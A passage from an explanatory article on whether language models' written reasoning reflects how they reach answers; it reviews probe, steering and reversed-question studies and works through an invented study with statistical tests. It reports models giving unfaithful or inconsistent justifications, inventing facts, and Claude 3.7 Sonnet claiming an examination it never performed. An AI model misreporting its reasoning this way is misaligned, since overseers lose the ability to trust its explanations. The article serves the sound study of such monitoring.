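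Cox and colleagues use non-entailment to argue that steering doesn't work just by changing the reasoning, because in these cases the answer changed while the reasoning stayed correct. But in a random sample of 200 responses, the judge, GPT-5-mini, labelled only 40 as non-entailment, compared with 47 as confabulation and 108 as "hallucination", meaning that a premise was false *and* the conclusion didn't follow. Hallucination became more common with stronger steering. When the judge labelled the sample again, 81.5% of its labels stayed the same. In the confabulation cases, the false premise came before the answer and may have helped to produce it.

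The steering also continued through the final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards the word "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have edited an answer the model had already committed to. Stopping the steering before the final sentence would show whether it affects the answer through the earlier text.

Steering barely worked on GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried. The probe was also much weaker there, except on anachronisms, where its AUC exceeded 0.9. They suggest that reinforcement learning had made the model rely more on its written reasoning, so that it worked out most answers as it wrote. This would explain why an early direction had little effect even where it predicted the answer. Alternatively, the method may have suited this model badly. A single negative result can't distinguish these explanations, but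 replacing the model's reasoning on the same questions would help.

### Detecting an answer adopted from a hint

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used a hint to supply the early answer. They gave three open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured one option. They called a model's reasoning *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, and *aligned* if it would have chosen that option anyway.

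Each hint was an expert's opinion, a label hidden in the formatting, or an answer already written into the model's own turn. The last is a given-answer condition, and it produced the most motivated reasoning.

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to distinguish motivated from aligned reasoning, and compared them with a GPT-5-nano monitor that read the question, the hint, the reasoning and the answer. Probes applied before the reasoning began did about as well as the monitor. Probes applied at the end did clearly better for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, but only slightly better for Llama-3.1-8B. In a harder task, early probes had to separate motivated reasoning from all other cases, including those where the model would resist the hint. They were far from perfect at this, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82.

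The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same kind, while the monitor was a small model given only instructions. For two of the three hints, the researchers also excluded reasoning that contained words such as "hint" or "expert", which would have been the easiest cases for a reader. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that, in a different task, interpretability tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript when Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing.

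It is also unclear whether the early probes detect a plan to rationalise. The hint favours an option the model would otherwise reject in cases of motivated reasoning, and the option it would choose anyway in cases of aligned reasoning. A probe could therefore separate the two by detecting only whether the hint conflicts with the model's own choice.

Another experiment shows that information can be present in a model without determining its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to identify the hinted option. At the end of the reasoning, the probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, even when the model had ignored the hint. In one of Qwen's middle layers, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance partway through and rose to 95% at the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares to answer. That seems plausible,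 but the model could also be returning to the hint to reject it.

### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Rationalisation can also appear without planted hints or edited reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models to compare two things, then asked again with the two swapped. For example, if the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, then the salt flat must be south of the river.

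Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 responses, usually by comparing latitudes. It also answered "no" to the second in 126 of 200, but this time it often argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but the model used a different standard for each question and reached the same answer.

The researchers built 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

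1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least five points.
3. The question it did worse on was one where this lean pointed to the wrong answer.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
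| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (not instruction-tuned) | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

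These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates don't describe current models. The rates also measure only one narrow pattern on questions about fairly obscure things, not how often a model rationalises in general.

The lowest rates are hard to interpret because a human check suggested that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, which is more than the unfaithfulness rate of nine entries in the table. Ambiguity less easily explains GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49%, which fell only to 12.81% when the researchers let the model answer "N/A". When they collected 100 responses per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the pairs first classed as unfaithful still counted as unfaithful.

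More thinking didn't always help Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It often declined to answer for lack of information when its thinking limit was smaller, but with the larger limit it answered more often, sometimes by inventing facts.

A different wording might also lead a model to recall different facts and reason honestly from them. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this explanation, and it fits much of their data. In the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs used inconsistent facts but the same type of argument. In 18%, the model changed its argument but not its facts, which differences in recall can't explain.

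They also looked for the lean towards "yes" or "no" inside Llama 3.3 70B before it began to reason. Their best probe explained about 67% of the variation in this lean between types of question, including types it hadn't trained on. That figure is probably somewhat high, because they picked the best probe from many layers and positions. It measures how well the probe predicts the average lean for a type of question, not the answer to a particular one.

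The same paper gives an example from mathematics in which the stated argument can't have justified the answer. The problem was to find the whole numbers $n$ for which an equation has solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for $n=2$, which failed, and then said that a careful examination had ruled out every $n$ above 1. The answer was correct, but the response contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the model identified the step as invalid.

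### From a predictable answer to a settled one

Suppose that a probe correctly predicts a model's answer before the model writes anything. Concluding from this that the model's reasoning was a rationalisation requires three further assumptions.

An answer can be predictable before the explanation begins without being fixed. On anachronisms, probes predicted the answers of all five models almost perfectly, yet opposing reasoning overturned more than half of the correct answers. The models leaned strongly towards an answer but still responded to the reasoning that followed.

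The second assumption, that an early leaning will last, can be wrong. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code. DeepSeek-R1 first leaned towards the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model's reasoning brought up the difference between the versions. The model then changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it. Someone who had checked only the first 37 steps would have concluded that the answer was settled.

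*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports a possible case of an answer settled before the explanation, using the car-wash question, on which Qwen3-8B nearly always recommends walking. Jo used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to infer which option Qwen favoured just before it stated a choice. The second model answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 responses that ended in "walk" and 5 of the 6 that ended in "drive". Jo suggests that Qwen leans towards walking by default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this. But "walk" was about as common before either answer, so it didn't predict Qwen's choice and may reflect the topic rather than a decision. The method also depended heavily on the question's wording. When the choice was already in the text, the second model identified it in 11 of 16 cases if the question offered "walk or drive", but in only 2 of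 16 if the question was open-ended.

A model may also settle its answer partway through its chain of thought. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) places a boundary within each chain. The model's early answers show real uncertainty before this boundary but nearly always match the final answer after it, when further steps seem to have no effect. The same chain can then contain reasoning that helped to produce the answer, followed by text that only justifies it.

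The third assumption is that reasoning does nothing when it confirms the model's first answer. A model might reason through 100 questions, correct its first answer on five and keep it on 95. If it would have changed any of those 95 answers had it found a mistake, its reasoning served as a check there too. Lewis-Lim and colleagues similarly note that a model may consider alternatives before returning to its first answer.

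The strength of the model's initial belief also complicates the comparison. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) finds that reasoning leaves answers unchanged mostly when this belief is strong, whereas unfaithful reasoning is more common when it is weak. Treating every unchanged answer as a rationalisation would therefore wrongly flag many cases.

A better experiment would first measure the model's confidence without reasoning, then compare questions with similar confidence. For each question, the experimenter would replace the reasoning with an equally fluent argument for another answer, and separately with irrelevant text of the same length. If a sound opposing argument changes the answer no more often than irrelevant text does, the model has probably stopped responding to reasons. If only the opposing argument changes the answer, the model leaned towards its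 original answer but could still be corrected by reasoning.

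## A complete study worked through with invented numbers

The controls are easier to judge when one study uses all of them. The study below is invented, and only the figures credited to a named paper are real.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model's explanations help produce its answers. The experimenter has 1,000 unrelated two-choice questions and one model with its hidden reasoning turned off. Every output contains an answer a program can read.

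| Condition | Questions | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation-first, two runs | 1,000 | Asks for the explanation, then the answer |
| Answer-first, two runs | 1,000 | Asks for the answer, then the explanation |
| Reworded prompt, in each order | 1,000 | Changes the wording but not the order |
| Irrelevant text, two runs | 1,000 | Puts text on another subject before the answer, as long as the model's own explanation |
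| Replaced reasoning | Those with the same answer in both orders | Swaps the model's explanation for an argument that supports the other option without naming it |
| Given answers | 500 of those same questions | Has the model explain its own answer and, separately, the other option |

The temperature stays at the model's usual setting throughout. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just to reduce noise. A lower temperature changes the behaviour under study, and it can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeat runs can't average out.

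### The order swap

The first run in each order gives these counts:

| | Answer-first right | Answer-first wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation-first right | 700 | 90 |
| Explanation-first wrong | 40 | 170 |

Each question has only two options, so if the model is wrong in both orders, it gives the same answer both times. Its answers therefore match on $700 + 170 = 870$ questions, and cross-order agreement is 87%. The model is right on 74% of questions when it answers first and 79% when it explains first, a gain of 5 percentage points.

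Two runs in the same order agree on 95% of questions, whichever order it is. The order effect is the gap between that baseline and the cross-order figure, $95 - 87 = 8$ points. Looking at all four runs together shows where it comes from:

| Pattern over the four runs | Questions |
|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 825 |
| One answer in both explanation-first runs, the other in both answer-first runs | 85 |
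| The two runs disagree in one order only | 80 |
| The two runs disagree in both orders | 10 |

If we pair any explanation-first run with any answer-first run, the 85 questions in the second row always mismatch and the 90 unstable questions mismatch about half the time, which gives $85 + 45 = 130$ mismatches. So about a third of the mismatches come from questions on which the model's answer varies anyway. The order effect is 80 questions, not 85, because a few unstable questions fall into the second row by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the order effect runs from about 6.2 to 9.8 points.

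### McNemar's test

The accuracy gain could still be luck. McNemar's test checks this using only the 130 questions on which exactly one order was right. If the order made no difference to accuracy, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either order, like a coin toss. We would expect about 65 in each direction, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{130}/2 \approx 5.7$. The observed 90 is 4.4 standard deviations above that. With $b$ and $c$ for the two counts, the usual form of the statistic is the square of this distance:

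$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(90-40)^2}{130} \approx 19.2$$

By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in 5% of studies and reach 19.2 or more in about one in 86,000 (p ≈ 0.00001). Noise between runs doesn't invalidate the test. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) explains why for a similar comparison. A single changed answer shows nothing, but random changes are as likely to go one way as the other.

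Using the same questions in both orders gives the gain a 95% margin of ±2.2 points, compared with ±3.7 if the experimenter had treated the two runs as results from different questions. To get the same precision from separate sets, the experimenter would need about 2.8 times as many questions in each. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds a median of 2.15 for this ratio across 40 pairs of real models.

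Averaging the two runs in each order narrows the margin only slightly, to ±2.0. Averaging often helps more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that random variation in the answers usually adds more noise to comparisons of two models than the choice of questions does.

McNemar's test has several versions, and the choice between them can matter when few answers differ. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend either the formula above or a variant called mid-p. They advise against the "exact conditional" version because it misses too many real differences. In one of their medical examples, 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The p-value was 0.033 with the formula and 0.053 with the exact version. Rastogi used the exact version, so the p-values in that experiment are, if anything, too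 high.

The test checks whether the two orders differ in accuracy, not how often they disagree. If the 130 mismatches had split 65 to 65, the statistic would be zero even though the orders would still disagree on 13% of questions. The 8-point order effect therefore needs its own confidence interval.

### How many questions the study needs

If mismatches occur on 13% of questions, a study needs about 400 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points. With only 100 questions, we would expect 9 mismatches in favour of explaining first and 4 against, which gives a statistic of 1.9, well below the threshold for significance.

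A small study that finds a significant effect will probably overestimate its size, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. With 13 mismatches, the result is significant only if they split at least 11 to 2, a gain of 9 points. So if the true gain is 5 points, every such study that detects it will report a gain of at least 9, nearly double the true figure.

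Grouping questions also reduces the amount of evidence. Suppose the 1,000 questions had instead been four questions on each of 250 passages. If the model misreads a passage in one order, all four answers may change together. McNemar's test would count those changes as four independent pieces of evidence, when they are closer to one.

*Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compares patients' answers with those of their relatives, uses an adjusted test for this situation. When every group is the same size, it simplifies to

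$$\chi^2_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k d_k\right)^2}{\sum_k d_k^2}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of questions in group $k$ that only explanation-first got right, minus the number that only answer-first got right. With one question per group, this is McNemar's formula again. Here is one way the 90 and 40 could fall across the passages:

| Net result for the passage, $d_k$ | Passages |
|---|---|
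| +4 | 10 |
| +3 | 10 |
| +1 | 20 |
| −1 | 8 |
| −3 | 4 |
| −4 | 5 |
| 0 | 193 |

The top of the fraction is still $50^2 = 2{,}500$, but the bottom rises from 130 to 394. The statistic falls from 19.2 to 6.3, and the p-value rises to 0.012. The margin of error becomes about 1.7 times as wide. On three real sets of grouped questions, Miller found that allowing for the groups made the margin 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as wide.

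Repeat runs of one question form a group too, so running 1,000 questions twice doesn't produce 2,000 independent results. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of software agents, therefore treats its 180 paired results as repeated measurements within 60 groups.

### Wording and length

Rewording the prompt without changing the order alters 65 answers, compared with 50 for a plain rerun. The wording may therefore account for 1.5 of the 8 points, leaving 6.5. The order swap changes far more answers than rewording does. Only the order swap changed the answer on 95 questions, and only the rewording did on 30, which gives a McNemar statistic of 33.8.

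If the experimenter had looked only at accuracy, they would have missed the effect of wording. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026), each of three models kept nearly the same average score across four versions of a prompt but passed different tasks depending on the version. Chen and colleagues put the spread from rewording at 11 to 58 times the spread from reruns, but they seem to have compared the spread of individual results with the spread of whole-test averages. Their figures imply that any two wordings gave different results on only 0.3% to 4.4% of tasks.

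Adding irrelevant text changes 60 of the answer-first answers, ten more than a rerun does. Two runs with irrelevant text agree on 95% of questions, the same baseline as before, so the added length accounts for about 1 of the 8 points. The added length doesn't help accuracy, since 31 of the changes correct a wrong answer and 29 make a correct answer wrong.

The ten-answer difference isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.20), but that doesn't prove the length had no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) instead reports how large an effect could still be, by taking a 90% confidence interval and finding the smallest range centred on zero that contains it. Here the interval runs from −0.3 to 2.3 points, so length probably accounts for no more than 2.3 points.

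This was worth checking because meaningless text can affect a model's behaviour. Kaplan trained a reasoning model partly on harmful advice and found that reasoning before answering hid most of the resulting change in its behaviour. Filler text in place of the reasoning seemed to hide about half as much.

### The replaced reasoning

The model switches to the other option on 522 of the 870 matching questions (60%) after reading an argument for that option. Irrelevant text changes its answer on only 44 of these questions, so the model is responding to the content of the arguments.

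Like Cox and colleagues' edits, this result shows that an argument can change the model's answer. It doesn't show that the model's own explanations had determined 60% of its answers, because on all 870 questions the model had given the same answer in the answer-first run, before it wrote any explanation.

The model may have ignored its explanations, or used them to reach answers it could also have reached without writing them. To find out which, the experimenter could change one premise in the model's explanation, delete the line that states the conclusion, and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls. The control would be an equally large change to an incidental detail.

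The 348 answers that didn't change are just as ambiguous. The other option is wrong on 700 of the 870 questions, so many of the arguments were for a wrong answer. Some may have failed because they were bad arguments, not because no argument could have changed the model's answer.

### The given answers

For each of 500 questions, a judge reads two explanations in random order, one for the model's own answer and one for the other option. The experimenter inserted both answers in the same way. The judge guesses which answer the model gave and is right on 290 pairs, or 58%, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 62%.

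This is better than chance (p ≈ 0.0003), but not by much. A judge that recognised 16% of the pairs with certainty and guessed on the rest would score 58% on average. This suggests that for most pairs, the judge could hardly tell the model's defence of its own answer from its defence of the alternative. The 58% does not measure what share of the explanations are faithful.

Even this small advantage may have little to do with whose answer it was. The model's own answer is correct in 400 of the 500 pairs, so a judge who leans towards correct answers will score above 50% without recognising anything about the model. Splitting the results helps:

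| Model's own answer | Pairs | Judge right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 241 | 60.3% |
| Wrong | 100 | 49 | 49.0% |

A lean towards correct answers raises the judge's score in the first row and lowers it in the second. If the lean is equally strong in both, averaging the two percentages cancels it out. The average is 54.6%, with an interval of roughly 49% to 60%. The interval includes 50%, so the experimenter can't say that the judge could tell which answers were the model's own.

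More pairs in which the model was wrong would settle this. With 500 pairs of each kind, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 4.6 points. Since only 17% of the questions have matching wrong answers, the study would need about 3,000 questions to get 500 of those pairs.

### Correcting for six tests

Each extra test raises the chance of a false positive. If there were no real effects, six independent tests at the 0.05 level would have a $1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$ chance of producing at least one significant result. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses this calculation for comparisons among four models.

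The Holm correction deals with this by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. With six tests, the experimenter multiplies the smallest by 6, the next by 5 and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. That test and all those after it count as non-significant. Menyhart, Weltz and Győrffy (2021) explain the procedure step by step in *MultipleTesting.com*.

| Comparison | p-value | Multiplied by | Corrected |
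|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing argument or irrelevant text: answers changed | Below 0.000001 | 6 | Below 0.00001 |
| Order swap or rewording: answers changed | Below 0.000001 | 5 | Below 0.00001 |
| Explanation-first or answer-first: accuracy | 0.00001 | 4 | 0.00005 |
| Judge's score or 50% | 0.0003 | 3 | 0.001 |
| Judge's score when the model was correct or wrong | 0.041 | 2 | 0.083 |
| Irrelevant text or a rerun: answers changed | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

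The correction changes one conclusion. Without it, the experimenter would have reported that the judge did better when the model was correct. That may well be true, but this study is only weak evidence for it.

The correction has to cover every comparison the experimenter made, including any left out of the write-up. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied this rule to a published ranking of nine models. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant.

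### What the experimenter can report

The experimenter can say that, for this model and questions like these, writing the explanation first changes the answer on about 8% of questions beyond the noise between runs, and raises accuracy by about 5 points. Neither wording nor length accounts for most of the effect. Written arguments also often change the model's answer, even on questions where the order doesn't matter.

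It would be wrong to report that 87% of the explanations are rationalisations, because the model may have used explanations it didn't need. The edited premises would help settle whether it did.

The study also does not show that the *content* of the explanations caused the 8-point effect, because explanations differ from the irrelevant text in style and layout as well as subject. The experimenter could replace the irrelevant text with the model's explanation of a different question, which would have the same style but different content. If that also changed few answers, the content would be the most likely cause.

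Finally, none of the six conditions tests explanatory faithfulness. That would take counterfactual inputs or a simulatability test.

Other studies will produce other combinations of results. The table applies when the differences are larger than chance would explain, and when any claim of "no difference" is reported with the largest difference the study could have missed.

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
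|---|---|---|
| Cross-order agreement equals the same-order baseline | Explaining first rarely changes the answer | Whether the explanation was idle or supported an answer the model could also reach without it |
| Cross-order agreement is below the baseline, and rewording changes fewer answers | Explaining first changes some answers | Whether the cause is content, length or format |
| The same, and irrelevant text changes no more answers than a rerun | Length is not the main cause | Whether the cause is content or format |
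| Irrelevant text changes as many answers as explaining first | The order swap is not evidence that content matters | Whether the two change the same answers in the same direction |
| Accuracy is equal in both orders, but agreement is below the baseline | The order matters, and its gains and losses cancel out | Whether the cause is content, length or format |
| An opposing argument changes many more answers than irrelevant text | Written reasoning can move the answer | Whether the original reasoning did |
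| An opposing argument changes no more answers than irrelevant text | The model did not respond to these arguments | Whether better arguments would have worked |
| A blinded judge scores close to 50% on given answers | The judge cannot tell the model's own answer from the quality of its explanation | Whether the model's ordinary explanations are accurate |
| The judge scores well above 50%, whether the model was right or wrong | Explanations of the model's own answers differ visibly from the others | Whether the difference reflects the model's real reasons |

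### Judging someone else's study

1. Did the model really answer first, with no hidden reasoning and no out-of-order writing?
2. Did the researchers run each order at least twice, and report agreement as well as accuracy?
3. How many answers were missing or misread in each condition?
4. Did they try a reworded prompt, and irrelevant text of the same length?
5. If they replaced the reasoning, did the replacement state the answer, and did they compare it with irrelevant text?
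6. If they assigned answers, did they separate the model's own answers from the correct ones?
7. How many independent questions did they have, after allowing for groups and repeat runs?
8. Did they correct for every comparison they made?
9. Where they report no effect, how large an effect could they have missed?
10. Do they claim that the answer depended on the explanation, or that the explanation is accurate, and did they test that particular claim?
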